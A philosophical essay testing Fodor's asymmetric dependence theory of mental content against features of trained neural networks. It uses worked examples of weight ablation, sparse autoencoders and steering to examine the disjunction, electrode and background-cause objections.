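# Testing Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory of content on the features of trained neural networks

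## Fodor's theory and what a network feature is

Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) was an American philosopher who taught at MIT, the City University of New York and Rutgers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* counts him among the most important philosophers of mind of his time. He held that thinking is computation over symbols in the brain, and that these symbols are about things, such as dogs or milk. With his asymmetric dependence theory, he tried to explain what makes a symbol about one thing and not another, using only cause and effect. He published the theory in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and revised it in *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990). In outline, a symbol means dog when dogs cause it by a law of nature and everything else that causes it does so only because dogs do.

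The same question arises for the components of a trained neural network. Researchers describe neurons that respond to dogs, curves, or French text, and they usually choose these labels by looking at what activates the neuron. The fact that a neuron responds to dogs doesn't settle whether it represents dogs. Fodor's theory is a detailed proposal for settling that from causal facts. Nobody seems to have published an experiment designed to test asymmetric dependence in a network, so the evidence has to come from studies done for other purposes.

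### Dogs, foxes and the possibility of error

A representation's content is what it is about, or what it presents as being the case. A tokening is one occurrence of a symbol, such as one utterance of the word "dog". Every causal theory of content starts from the idea that a mental symbol is about dogs because dogs cause its tokenings. On the simplest version, if dogs reliably cause a certain type of brain event, for example when someone sees one, then events of that type are about dogs.

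Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, gave reasons for preferring causation to the older idea that a symbol represents its object by resembling it. If a symbol resembles its object, the object also resembles the symbol, but it doesn't thereby represent it. A thought about a particular tiger would also resemble any look-alike tiger, whereas causation can single out the one tiger that left a set of tracks. Fodor also required any acceptable theory to state the condition under which a symbol represents something without using words like "means", "refers" or "believes", because those are the things that need explaining. Philosophers call a theory that meets this requirement naturalistic.

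A fox in the field at dusk can look like a dog and cause the same brain event. Anyone would call this mistaking a fox for a dog, but the simple causal view doesn't justify that description. Since foxes at dusk also cause the symbol, on this view the symbol is about dogs or foxes. The animal in the field is a dog or a fox, so the thought is true. Anything that causes the symbol would become part of its content in the same way, and nobody could ever be wrong. The disjunction problem is to explain why a symbol that both dogs and foxes cause means dog, and not dog-or-fox.

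The fox example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, which traces the problem to Fodor's 1984 paper. In Fodor's own version, situations of type S cause a symbol R, and situations of some other type T occasionally cause R too. R therefore correlates better with S-or-T than with S. Suppose R occurs a hundred times, ninety because of dogs and ten because of foxes. "Dog" fits ninety of the cases, and "dog or fox" fits all hundred. If the best correlation determines content, R means "dog or fox", and the cases caused by foxes, which Fodor calls "wild" and which we would like to count as false, come out true.

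Much of Fodor's paper argues that the available repairs fail. Fred Dretske, whose 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* gave the most developed causal theory of the day, had proposed that a symbol's content is fixed during a learning period, when a teacher ensures that only dogs cause the symbol. If foxes cause it afterwards, those uses are errors. Fodor replied that what would have happened during the lessons also matters. If a fox had turned up at dusk, it would have caused the symbol too, so the pupil had already acquired a link to dogs or foxes. Dretske could add that the teacher would have corrected the pupil, but then the symbol's content would depend on the teacher's intentions, which are themselves states with content.

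An appeal to normal conditions has the same problem. A tree adds one ring a year in normal weather, so twelve rings stand for twelve years. It does not follow that a ring-like mark made by a wood-boring insect also stands for a year, since it may stand for the insect. In 1984 Fodor thought the least bad solution was to appeal to natural function, and wrote that mental symbols represent by virtue of "the natural teleology of the cognitive mechanisms", but in 1987 he made a different proposal.

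### The clauses

Rønning (2008), in *Naturalizing Meaning*, contrasts Fodor's new proposal with earlier ones. Dretske and the defenders of normal conditions had looked for a privileged situation in which only dogs could cause the symbol. Fodor considered every situation, including those that produce errors, and looked at how the causal laws depend on one another.

Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, sets out the 1990 version with page references. In slightly plainer words, a symbol "X" means X if:

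1. it is a law that Xs cause "X"s;
2. Xs have actually caused some "X"s;
3. for every other kind Y whose members actually cause "X"s, the Y link depends asymmetrically on the X link, and does so synchronically, that is, at one and the same time;
4. things other than Xs have actually caused some "X"s.

A link is the lawlike tendency of things of one kind to cause tokenings of a given symbol. Link Y depends asymmetrically on link X when breaking X would also break Y, but breaking Y would not break X. Rønning gives the example of riding a bike, which depends on having one, whereas someone who stops riding still has the bike.

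The list opens with "if" rather than "if and only if", so Fodor's later theory offers only a sufficient condition for representation. In 1984 he had described the goal as a condition both necessary and sufficient. The later theory also covers only simple symbols, those with no meaningful parts. A symbol that fails the test may still mean something for reasons the theory does not cover, so a negative result shows only that asymmetric dependence does not give the symbol that content.

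For a symbol to mean dog, Fodor's theory requires that something other than a dog has also caused it. He added this requirement to distinguish meaning from information, which is far more common. Smoke carries information about fire, and tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but neither is a thought. Fodor held that a symbol's meaning, unlike information, stays the same while its causes vary, a property he called robustness. Most thoughts about horses, for example, occur with no horse in sight, and remembering an old western is enough to cause one. Rønning quotes Fodor as saying that explaining robustness and solving the disjunction problem are the same task.

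### What changed between 1987 and 1990

In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor started from what he called the crude causal theory, on which a symbol expresses whatever property reliably causes its tokenings. This theory has two obvious defects: some things that are not cats cause "cat", and some cats do not. Fodor proposed asymmetric dependence to fix the first. Uslu (2024), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, states it as two conditionals, that non-cats would not cause the symbol if cats did not, and that cats would cause it even if non-cats did not. To fix the second defect, Fodor turned to psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli give rise to sensations. He hoped it could specify, without appealing to meaning, the circumstances in which a cat is bound to cause the symbol. By 1990 he was content with a law that has exceptions, such as a cat that goes unnoticed in the dark.

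The requirement that Xs have actually caused some "X"s belongs to the 1990 version. The Stanford Encyclopedia's summary includes only the law, the asymmetric dependence and the synchrony. Mariano and Rønning both cite page 121 of the 1990 book for this requirement, so there is little doubt that it is part of the theory.

Fodor added the requirement about actual history because any theory built purely on laws has a weakness. Imagine a substance, which philosophers call XYZ, that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemistry. If a thinker could not tell the two apart in any possible circumstances, every law linking water to her symbol would be matched by one linking XYZ to it, and the symbol would mean "water or XYZ". Counting actual history excludes XYZ, provided that no XYZ has ever caused anyone to think "water". But the requirement creates a problem for "unicorn". On a pure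 law theory, "unicorn" can mean unicorn because unicorns would cause it if there were any. If actual causes are required, "unicorn" has to get its meaning in some other way, presumably as a compound of simpler symbols. Rønning reports the philosopher Paul Boghossian's complaint that Fodor owed an argument for this. Rønning thinks the complaint is fair, though he does not find the consequence absurd.

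Fodor's treatment of disjunctions also changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* cites one account on page 109 of the 1987 book and another on page 91 of the 1990 book, and cautions that both differ from the encyclopedia's own. In the 1990 passage, which Rønning quotes, Fodor supposes that cats sometimes cause "cow". The symbol still means cow, not cow-or-cat, since cats cause it only because cows do. He tests the link from cats to "cow" directly and doesn't need a law about cows-or-cats.

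### Laws, exceptions and breaking a link

The theory is about laws, or nomic relations. A law differs from a regularity that happens to hold because it also supports claims about cases that never came up. If it is a law that dogs cause "X"s, then the dog next door would have caused an "X" had it wandered into view. By contrast, even if every coin in someone's pocket is silver, it doesn't follow that a copper coin would turn silver if put there.

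Laws outside basic physics have exceptions. Fodor's example, in a passage that Rønning quotes, is the law that a meandering river wears away its outer bank. This doesn't happen where someone has built a wall along the bank, or where the water carries no particles to scrape it. The law works through a mechanism, and when something disables the mechanism, the effect doesn't occur but the law is still true. Psychological laws work the same way, so a dog that passes unseen at midnight is not a counterexample to one.

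Fodor took such laws to be more basic than the conditionals, or "what if" statements, that they support. He thought a person could know that two properties are lawfully related and have little idea which conditionals follow. An experimenter who breaks a link and observes the result learns that some conditional is true. This is evidence about how the laws depend on one another, but it can mislead if the intervention also disturbs something else.

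To break a link is to change the system so that things of that kind no longer cause the symbol. Fodor had to be more exact than this, because the philosopher Ned Block pointed out to him that "cow" might have meant tree. In a world where it does, trees cause "cow" and cows do not, so it is false that nothing could cause "cow" if cows didn't. Fodor replied that the break has to come with all else equal. Block's world contains two changes: cows have stopped causing "cow", and trees have independently started. The fair comparison, in the vocabulary of possible worlds, is between these two:

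- a world where cows cause "cow" and nothing else does;
- a world where something else causes "cow" and cows do not.

Asymmetric dependence holds if the world where only cows cause "cow" is nearer to the actual world, meaning that less has to change to reach it. An ideal experiment would make the smallest change that stops dogs from causing the symbol, then check whether foxes still cause it.

### The fox, the question and the disjunction

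Foxes cause an observer's dog symbol at dusk because they look like dogs in bad light, and things that look like dogs cause the symbol. If the observer has a torch, foxes no longer cause the symbol, but dogs still do. If the observer is instead altered so that a dog in plain view no longer causes the symbol, foxes stop causing it too, because they caused it only by looking like dogs. The link between foxes and the symbol depends on the link between dogs and the symbol, but not the other way round. On Fodor's theory, the symbol therefore means dog, and an observer who applies it to a fox has made a mistake.

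This result depends on where the causal link between dogs and the symbol breaks. If all dogs changed their appearance overnight, they would stop causing the symbol, but foxes at dusk would still look the way dogs used to look and would presumably go on causing it. Fodor has to treat this as the wrong sort of break. The difficulty is closely related to the distality problem, which is to explain why the symbol means the dog and not a nearer step in the causal chain, such as the image on the retina.

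The question "What animal is called Fido?" can cause the dog symbol to occur in a listener when no dog is present and nobody has made a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the dependence seems right here too, since the question can cause the symbol only because dogs can. It is easy to accept that the link from dogs to the symbol doesn't depend on the link from the question, because a listener who forgets the name Fido will still recognise dogs. It is harder to accept that the question link depends on the dog link. A person who lost the ability to recognise dogs by sight might still answer the question correctly, and think of dogs while doing it. A defender of Fodor can reply that sight is only one route, and that the dog link remains as long as barking or the feel of a wet nose still causes the symbol. That reply is fair, but it makes the dependence much harder to observe, because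 an experimenter would have to block every route from dogs to the symbol while leaving the route from the question intact.

The remaining candidate is the one that raised the problem, the disjunctive content dog-or-fox. If dogs cause the symbol and foxes cause it, then it seems to be a law that dogs-or-foxes cause it, and perhaps that law fixes the content. The encyclopedia's answer is to apply the test to the disjunctive law itself. Breaking the law about dogs also breaks the disjunctive law, since foxes cause the symbol only because dogs do. But the law about dogs can survive when the disjunctive law is broken, since dogs may be enough to cause the symbol by themselves. This answer depends heavily on Fodor's "all else equal", which has to mean that the disjunctive law is broken in the least disruptive way, by removing the link from foxes to the symbol and keeping the link from dogs. Removing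 the link from dogs would remove the link from foxes too.

A symbol with a truly mixed set of causes would behave differently. Removing either its link to dogs or its link to foxes would leave the other link intact. Foxes would therefore cause the symbol independently, and the clauses would rule out dog as its content, whether or not they could also establish dog-or-fox as its content. An experiment could in principle detect this difference.

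### Pavlov's bell

Pavlov's dogs salivated at food and then, after enough pairings of food with a bell, at the bell. The bell causes salivation only because food does, but food's effect does not depend on the bell's. If dependence in how the dogs acquired the response counts, this is asymmetric dependence, and salivation should mean food. The Stanford Encyclopedia allows that salivation may be a natural sign of food, as smoke is of fire. But salivation is not a thought about food and cannot be false.

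Fodor discussed the case in 1987, and it is why the dependence has to be synchronic, meaning that if the X link breaks, the Y links must break at the same moment. After training, the bell causes salivation by itself. If the effect of food were blocked, the bell would still work, at least for a while, so the bell link does not depend on the food link in the required sense. That answer assumes that the bell acts by a separate path. If it worked only by arousing an expectation of food, and the block also stopped that expectation from causing salivation, the bell would stop working too. Fodor would then have to say that salivation is not a symbol to begin with.

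The encyclopedia adds a case in which someone learns to apply a symbol to dogs entirely by observing foxes. The symbol's link to dogs exists because of foxes, but no one would want to say that the symbol therefore means fox. If the dependence is read synchronically, as a relation between the links at one time, how the person learned the symbol doesn't affect its meaning.

A network component might respond to foxes only because it had earlier come to respond to dogs during training. That history does not by itself satisfy Fodor's condition, which requires that preventing dogs from activating the component in the finished network would also prevent foxes from activating it. A study that retrains a model on altered data mainly provides evidence about how these links arose, so further argument is needed to show how they now depend on each other.

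### Locking

In later work, especially the 1998 book *Concepts*, Fodor wrote of minds being "locked" to properties. Locking is his name for whatever relation ties a symbol to a property and gives the symbol its content. For Fodor, to have the concept of a dog is to have a symbol locked to the property of being a dog. Asymmetric dependence among laws is a proposal about what locking is.

A philosopher can accept that concepts are locked to properties without accepting that asymmetric dependence explains the locking. Horsey (2006), in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, adopts Fodor's wider position, informational atomism, and defines it by two theses: lawlike relations between mind and world constitute content entirely, and the concepts that single words express have no internal structure. Neither thesis includes asymmetric dependence. If the asymmetric dependence condition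 failed for every component of every network, a follower of Fodor could still hold that some components are locked to properties and look for another explanation of the locking.

### What could play the part of the symbol

Applying Fodor's theory to a network requires a candidate for the symbol and a rule for when the symbol occurs. The candidate is usually called a "feature", a term that here covers single neurons, directions in activation space and the units of sparse autoencoders.

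A network computes in layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, and a neuron is one place in that list. A tokening of the neuron is an occasion on which its number rises above a chosen threshold, for instance on one photograph or at one position in a text. (Engineers use "token" differently, for a fragment of text that a language model processes as a unit.) Neurons are the simplest candidates for features, but often poor ones, because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. A neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars is a direct case of the disjunction problem. If its links to cat faces and to car fronts are independent, as they probably are, Fodor's clauses assign it neither content.

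A direction in activation space, the space of all possible lists of a layer's activations, assigns a fixed weight to each neuron in the layer. The sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, measures how far the layer's state points in that direction. If two neurons have activations of 3 and 4 and weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the sum is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. With a threshold of 4.5, this counts as a tokening of the direction, although neither neuron's activation exceeds 4.5.

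Researchers often find a direction by comparing activations on labelled examples, such as pictures with and without dogs. The labels bring human judgments of meaning into the search. Fodor's rules allow this as long as the labels are used only to pick a candidate direction. Whether that direction means dog must then depend on what causes it to activate and how those causes are related.

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that gets its directions without labels. It takes the activations of one layer, a list x, and has to rewrite x using a few items from a large dictionary. A layer with four thousand neurons might get a dictionary of a hundred thousand units. Each unit *i* has a set of detecting weights e_i and a bias b_i, and its activation is

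f_i = max(0, e_i · x + b_i).

The dot stands for the same multiply-and-add as before, and anything below zero becomes zero. Each unit also has its own direction, d_i, and the autoencoder rebuilds the original list as a constant plus the sum of f_i d_i over all the units. In the standard version, training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared distance between x and its reconstruction plus a multiple of the sum of all the f_i. The penalty on the f_i discourages having many units on at once, so for any one input nearly all the f_i are exactly zero. Researchers hope that units will then respond to a single kind of thing more often than neurons do.

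A tokening of a dictionary unit is an occasion on which f_i exceeds the threshold. Zero is the obvious threshold, since most units are at zero most of the time, but the choice affects which kinds count as causes. Weak activations may come from a looser mix of inputs than strong ones. With the threshold at zero, a unit may respond to dogs, foxes and the occasional fur coat, and with a high enough threshold perhaps only to dogs. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the disjunction problem, because it repeats the appeal to a privileged situation in which errors cannot happen, and Fodor wanted to leave the errors in and explain them. A fair test fixes the threshold beforehand and measures how the fox link depends on the dog link at that setting.

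The autoencoder that contains the dictionary units is not part of the model it describes. The model runs just as well without it, so a tokening of a unit is strictly an event in the autoencoder. Treating the unit as one of the model's representations requires assuming that its direction d_i picks out something the model uses. Fodor's clauses do not guarantee this, because they concern the causes of a symbol, not its effects.

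### The theory restated for a feature

Let F be a feature of any of these sorts, in a trained network with its weights fixed and with a threshold chosen in advance. F means X if:

1. it is a law that Xs switch F on;
2. Xs have actually switched F on at some time;
3. for every other kind Y that actually switches F on, breaking the X link would at once break the Y link, and breaking the Y link would leave the X link standing;
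4. things other than Xs have actually switched F on.

With fixed weights, the same input gives the same activation, apart from small numerical noise. This isn't enough for Fodor, because his laws concern kinds of thing, and dogs as a kind will activate F with exceptions, such as a dog in deep shadow or one seen from behind. To show that the tendency is lawful, an experimenter has to test dogs that weren't used to identify F and find that most of them activate it. The network also receives only pixels or words, so the distality problem arises again, since it is unclear whether the law extends beyond those inputs to the animal.

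The requirement of an actual cause can be met for dogs by showing the network one dog, but it can't be met for dragons, which don't exist. The robustness requirement is rarely an obstacle, because few features respond to only one kind of thing. Nearly all the difficulty lies in asymmetric dependence. For a single pair of kinds, an experiment that could break each link cleanly, by cutting connections or otherwise, would have four possible outcomes.

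| With the dog link broken, do foxes still switch F on? | With the fox link broken, do dogs still switch F on? | How the links are related |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The fox link depends asymmetrically on the dog link; F may mean dog |
| Yes | Yes | The links are independent; the clauses do not give F the content dog |
| No | No | Each link depends on the other; the clauses give F neither content |
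| Yes | No | The dog link depends asymmetrically on the fox link; F may mean fox |

The first row uses "may" because the condition applies to every kind of thing that actually activates F, not just foxes. Wolves, stuffed toys and the word "Fido" also need checking. A single independent cause refutes the claim that F means dog by Fodor's standard, but passing any finite number of checks doesn't establish it.

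Treating network features as Fodor's symbols is a substantial assumption. His symbols belong to a language of thought, an inner code that, according to the Internet Encyclopedia, has a syntax and builds the meanings of whole thoughts from the meanings of their parts. The symbol for dog can appear in both *the dog is on the deck* and *the deck is under the dog*. A direction that is active to varying degrees has no obvious grammar of that sort. Fodor also spent part of his career arguing against certain network models of the mind.

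Treating a network feature as a symbol in Fodor's sense has some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the bearers of causally determined content will be something like the firing of a neuron or set of neurons. It also says that a computer that genuinely thinks would need internal parts whose content doesn't depend on human convention. Mariano objects that Fodor cannot assume the string of letters c-o-w is the word "cow", because he must identify his symbols by physical shape alone. This is less of a problem for features than for English words, because a feature's weights and threshold determine when it occurs, and we can check that without knowing what it means.

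We cannot tell from the weights whether F is a symbol. Rønning objects that Fodor relies on the notion of a symbol to avoid the conclusion that smoke means fire, but never says in naturalistic terms what makes something a symbol. If that is right, a feature that met every clause might mean dog, or the clauses might be too easy for non-symbols to satisfy and the feature would be one more example.

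## Objections to the theory and the forms they take in a network

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa published at least three papers against Fodor's revised theory between 1992 and 1994. The first, *"X" means X* (1992), argues that his conditions are both too strong and too weak. They are too strong if a symbol that means dog can fail them, and too weak if something can meet them without meaning dog. Fodor offered only a sufficient condition, so a symbol that means dog but fails the conditions doesn't refute him, though the theory would be of little use if nearly every symbol failed. A single clear case of a symbol that met the conditions but meant something else would refute the theory.

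### Why foxes should depend on dogs

Fodor set out to explain meaning by dependence, so he needed an account of the dependence that did not assume meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the objection that he does assume it to Seager (1993), Adams and Aizawa (1994), Wallis (1995) and Gibson (1996). A symbol in the brain is some set of neurochemical events, and one would expect many natural causes to be able to produce those events independently. Fodor therefore has to explain why foxes can produce them only because dogs can. One could reply that the symbol means dog, that the thinker has another symbol for foxes, and that she associates foxes with dogs. That may well be true of most thinkers, but it assumes what the symbols mean.

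The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar complaint in his lecture *A Theory of Reference* (Gifford Archives). If someone asked him what would happen if cats didn't cause the word "cat", he would ask what situation they had in mind. If they meant one in which "cat" refers to a different kind of thing, Putnam could work out that pictures of cats would stop prompting the word. But he would have to use the notion of reference, which Fodor was trying to define.

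A defender can instead try to explain the dependence by appearances. Uslu reports an argument from Antony and Levine's *The Nomic and the Robust* (1991) that cows on dark nights cause the symbol for horses because they share some of the horse's visible properties, such as having four legs. Both animals plausibly cast the same patterns of light on the retina. If so, cows cause the symbol through a causal path that already leads from horses to the symbol, and the defender can explain the dependence without mentioning what the symbol means.

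This explanation covers mistakes but not associations. Milk makes people think of cows, though it looks nothing like a cow. Aytekin and Sayan, whose objection Uslu discusses, conclude that breaking the link from cows to the symbol need not disturb the link from milk. Uslu answers that milk and cows are related historically, since without cows nobody would know what cow's milk is. That is true, but it concerns how the milk link arose, and Fodor's synchrony requirement rules out appeals to that kind of history, as it did for Pavlov's bell.

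Fish (2000), in *Asymmetry in Action*, says that perhaps the most significant failing critics have found in the theory is that it begs the question. He argues that even a promising reply to this charge cannot succeed, given how Fodor tackled the original problems. He thinks the objection looks intractable because Fodor tried to solve every problem of a naturalistic theory at once, and that asymmetric dependence might still prove attractive if its targets were chosen more carefully. For example, the theory could cover mistakes but not associations. It could then rely on shared appearance, but some other account would have to explain why milk is not part of the content of "cow".

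### The same dependence in the weights

In a network, the shared path is a set of connections that an experimenter can inspect. Suppose a vision network has an early unit that responds to dog-like outlines, and a feature F that receives its output through a single connection. F's activation is the unit's activation times the connection's weight, and F counts as on above 5. The unit's activation is 10 for a dog in good light, 6 for a fox at dusk, and 14 for a cartoon dog with exaggerated ears and muzzle. The experimenter then lowers the weight in steps.

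| Weight of the connection | Fox at dusk | Dog in good light | Cartoon dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.0, on | 10.0, on | 14.0, on |
| 0.7 | 4.2, off | 7.0, on | 9.8, on |
| 0.4 | 2.4, off | 4.0, off | 5.6, on |
| 0.3 | 1.8, off | 3.0, off | 4.2, off |

At a weight of 0.7, the fox link is broken and the dog link remains. Any weight low enough to break the dog link also breaks the fox link. When links are broken this way, then, the fox link depends asymmetrically on the dog link, because both animals use the same connection and foxes drive it less strongly. Critics asked how such a dependence could exist unless the symbol already meant dog, but here the difference in strength produces it, whatever the symbol means.

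The cartoon shows a problem with this answer. At a weight of 0.4, the cartoon still switches F on and dogs do not, so by the same test the dog link depends asymmetrically on the cartoon link. F would then mean cartoon dogs, and every response to a real dog would be a mistake. The test found the strongest cause of F, which matches the label a researcher would choose only if dogs happen to be that cause. Adams and Aizawa called this fault being too weak, and an experimenter could easily run into it, because it is easy to find inputs that drive a unit harder than natural examples do.

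A different edit makes foxes activate F more strongly than dogs do. Suppose another unit responds to curled tails, which these dogs have and foxes lack, so that it reaches 1 for a dog and 0 for a fox. If the experimenter connects it to F with a weight of −6 and changes nothing else, a dog gives F 10 − 6 = 4 and a fox still gives it 6, so foxes now switch F on and dogs do not. Fodor's reply to Block about the word "cow" and trees does not exclude this edit, because in Block's imagined world something new had started to cause the word, whereas here foxes have the same effect on F as before.

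Fodor could say that the second edit is the larger change, so the world it creates is further from the actual one. It looks larger because it adds a connection of size 6, while the other edit only reduces a weight from 1 to 0.5. But the size of a weight depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. In many common networks, an engineer can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100 without changing what the network computes. After that adjustment, the tail unit reaches 100 for a dog, and a connection of −0.06 has the same effect as −6 did before. By the same measure, the second edit, which removes dogs and keeps foxes, is now the smaller one.

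Measuring the change by behaviour is worse for Fodor's theory. An edit that stops only dogs from activating F always alters fewer of F's responses than one that stops both dogs and foxes. If the nearest world is the one with the fewest altered responses, the test must use the dog-only edit whenever one is possible. Foxes still activate F after that edit, so the fox link counts as independent of the dog link, and hardly any feature could pass the test.

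Fodor could decline to choose a measure because he took the relations between laws to be more basic than any statement about what would happen after a change. An experimenter, however, has to make a particular edit. Putnam doubted that ordinary speakers could make sense of a question like "what if cats didn't cause 'cat'?" A network makes such questions easier to answer, since an exactly specified edit has an exact result. But Putnam also held that whoever evaluates a conditional must judge which imagined cases are reasonable to consider, given what the speaker had in mind, and his point still applies to the choice of edit. A researcher who reduces the outline connection because "that is how F recognises dogs" has made such a judgment, probably by using the label "dog".

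### Selection for a use

The cartoon dog activates F more strongly than any real dog does, yet it seems wrong to say that F is about cartoons if the training data contained almost none. Function-based theories of content explain why. On these theories, a representation is about whatever its function is to respond to, and it acquired that function through some process of selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a mercury thermometer. The height of the column depends on air pressure as well as temperature, so the same tube could serve as a pressure gauge, and its function determines which of the two it measures. Mental representations usually get their functions from natural selection or learning. If some rabbits have neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze, those rabbits survive more often, and their descendants have neurons whose function is to register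 dogs.

Training can play the same part in a network, by repeatedly adjusting each weight to reduce the network's errors on the training examples. If the connection from the outline unit to F grew because responding to dogs reduced errors, then dogs explain why the connection is there. Foxes at dusk and cartoons also activate F through it, but they don't explain why it is there. This gives the intended verdict for both without a measure of distance between possible worlds. It also suggests that F may be about dogs because training selected for responses to dogs, and that asymmetric dependence, where it is found, may be only a symptom of that selection.

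Fodor's objections to function-based theories do not all apply equally well to networks. He thought it implausible that natural selection could work on details as fine as individual mental representations, since brains are plastic and vary a good deal. Gradient-based training, by contrast, adjusts weights individually. He also complained that there is no principled point at which a child has finished learning a word and begun to use it. Many networks have such a point, because engineers stop training at a known step and fix the weights.

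His remaining objection is harder to answer. A rabbit that freezes at dog look-alikes survives as well as one that freezes at dogs, so selection does not seem to favour one description over the other. Millikan and Neander replied that only real dogs eat rabbits, which makes dogs the better explanation of why the neurons spread. Agar then pointed out that this reasoning supports a content such as "predator of a certain kind" rather than "dog". A classifier has no predators. If it learned from labelled photographs, its errors fell whenever F responded to things the labellers had called dogs. Had they called some foxes dogs, the same process would have strengthened F's response to those foxes. F's function is then to respond to whatever people labelled "dog", and people label things using words they already understand. Fodor made the same complaint about the teacher in Dretske's theory.

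So selection is a better guide than dependence to which of F's causes matters, but in a labelled network selection is partly guided by what people mean by the labels. That might not be a problem for someone who only wants to know what F is about, but it means the account isn't the kind Fodor wanted, which would explain content without relying on anything that already has content.

### Electrodes and steering

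The next objection is that a symbol can have causes that don't depend on the thing it means. In *Fodorian Semantics, Pathologies, and "Block's Problem"* (1993), Adams and Aizawa imagined a surgeon who puts microelectrodes into someone's brain and fires them in the sequence that produces the person's "cow" symbol. The electrodes' power to produce the symbol doesn't seem to depend on cows' power to produce it. A blow to the head, a hallucinogenic drug, a tumour or a chemical imbalance might have the same effect. One such independent cause is enough for the symbol to fail Fodor's test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, if essentially all brain events can be brought about artificially, Fodor's condition will rarely or never be met, and the theory will have little to do with cognitive science in practice.

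For most brains the electrodes are imaginary. Researchers who study networks do the equivalent all the time. They call it steering, which means switching a feature on or off directly, without any input that would normally do so. Let F be a direction with weights **w**, scaled so that **w** · **w** = 1, and let **h** be the list of activations in its layer. F's activation is **w** · **h**. To steer, the researcher adds a multiple α of **w** to **h** while the network is running, and F's activation becomes

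**w** · (**h** + α**w**) = **w** · **h** + α.

If the input contains nothing relevant and F is 0, steering with α = 5 raises it to 5, above a threshold of 4.5. The added term contains no weights from earlier layers, so the researcher could delete every connection through which dogs activate F and steering would still raise F by the same amount. This independence follows from the equation for a feature, whereas in a brain we can only reasonably suppose that the electrodes' power does not depend on cows.

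Uslu defends Fodor by calling such causes pseudo-causes, or at best secondary ones. On this view, a drug can trigger the "cow" symbol, but the real cause is still the connection between cows and the symbol. He borrows the story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black and white room and can't imagine red until she has seen a tomato. He argues that, in the same way, nobody could have a "cow" symbol caused by a drug without knowing what it is like to see a cow. But this again concerns how a person acquired an ability. It doesn't show that the drug would stop working if cows now stopped causing the symbol, and in a steered network we know the corresponding claim is false. A defender could insist that after the cut the number in F is no longer a tokening of the same symbol. Fodor can't say that without circularity, because he has to identify symbols by their physical form, and the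 form has not changed.

A second defence relies on the word "actually" in Fodor's clause, which limits the clause to things that have in fact caused the symbol. Electrodes that nobody has inserted don't count, so most people would keep their thoughts about cows, and a feature that nobody has steered would keep its content. But a single steering experiment would destroy that content. Two copies of a network could have identical weights, receive identical photographs and give identical answers. If a researcher steered F once in the first copy and never in the second, F could mean dog only in the second, although the two copies would behave alike from then on. Such a notion of content would be useless to people who study networks, and it is hard to see why it would be any better for brains.

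In 1994 Ted Warfield proposed a repair that reinterpreted one of Fodor's conditions and added a new one. Adams and Aizawa (1994), in *"X" means X: Fodor/Warfield Semantics*, replied that they had suggested both moves themselves, and that neither saves the theory from being both too strong and too weak. Any repair of this kind must specify, without mentioning meaning, which causes don't count. A clause that excluded "causes irrelevant to what the symbol is about" would be circular, and one that listed electrodes, drugs and tumours would be arbitrary, since it would include no reason for leaving foxes off the list.

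Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory (1999), a rival causal account described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, handles interventions differently. It covers only terms for natural kinds, such as dogs or gold. On this theory, a term refers to the natural kind whose members most efficiently cause it. Suppose a thinker meets six members of one kind and three of another, and the symbol is caused by four of the six and all of the three. The symbol refers to the second kind because a higher proportion of its members caused the symbol, even though the first kind caused it more often. Only episodes that occurred count, so an electrode that nobody used is irrelevant. Electrodes are also not a natural kind. A drug such as LSD may well be one, but Rupert can say its effects are too diffuse for it to be the most efficient cause of any particular symbol.

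Two of these three defences fail against steering. Steering actually happens, and it is not diffuse, since the researcher aims it at one feature. If steering switches F on in 100 cases out of 100 and dogs do so in 90 out of 100, steering is the more efficient cause. Only the restriction to natural kinds keeps F from referring to steering, and that restriction also rules out much of what researchers want to say about networks, because French text and the fronts of cars are not natural kinds either.

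The most promising way to exclude causes in a network is to count only those that act through the input, without any intervention on the weights or intermediate activations. This rule doesn't mention meaning, and a researcher can check whether a cause satisfies it. It also differs from the appeal to normal conditions that Fodor rejected, because it doesn't exclude the fox at dusk, which arrives through the input and still has to be explained. The rule would be hard to apply to a brain, because people can think of cows for reasons that have little to do with what is reaching their senses at the time. A language model's earlier words can also lead it to the topic of cows, but they return to it as part of its input, so they fall within the rule.

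One reason to regard this exclusion as principled is that the theory seems to need it for another purpose. In the Gifford Archives lecture, Putnam points out that the past behaviour of English speakers contributes to every use of the word "cat". Without that behaviour the word would not exist, so cats could not cause its use. But if cats didn't cause its use, past speakers would still have contributed to whatever uses it had. The link between cats and the word therefore depends asymmetrically on the link between past behaviour and the word, so by Fodor's theory "cat" ought to mean the past behaviour of English speakers. Putnam accepts that Fodor would not count this behaviour as a cause in the ordinary sense. But the ordinary distinction between a cause and a background condition depends on what interests us. We may, for example, blame a heart attack on the patient's diet or on his blood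 pressure. Being interested in something already means having a thought about it, and Fodor wanted to explain how thoughts can be about things.

The electricity supply plays the same role for a network as past speakers do for the word. Dogs could not activate F without electricity, but electricity would still contribute to F's other activations if dogs stopped activating F. If the experimenter holds the power and the weights fixed and varies only the input, electricity no longer counts as a cause, and excluding it doesn't require an appeal to anyone's interests. The same rule also excludes steering.

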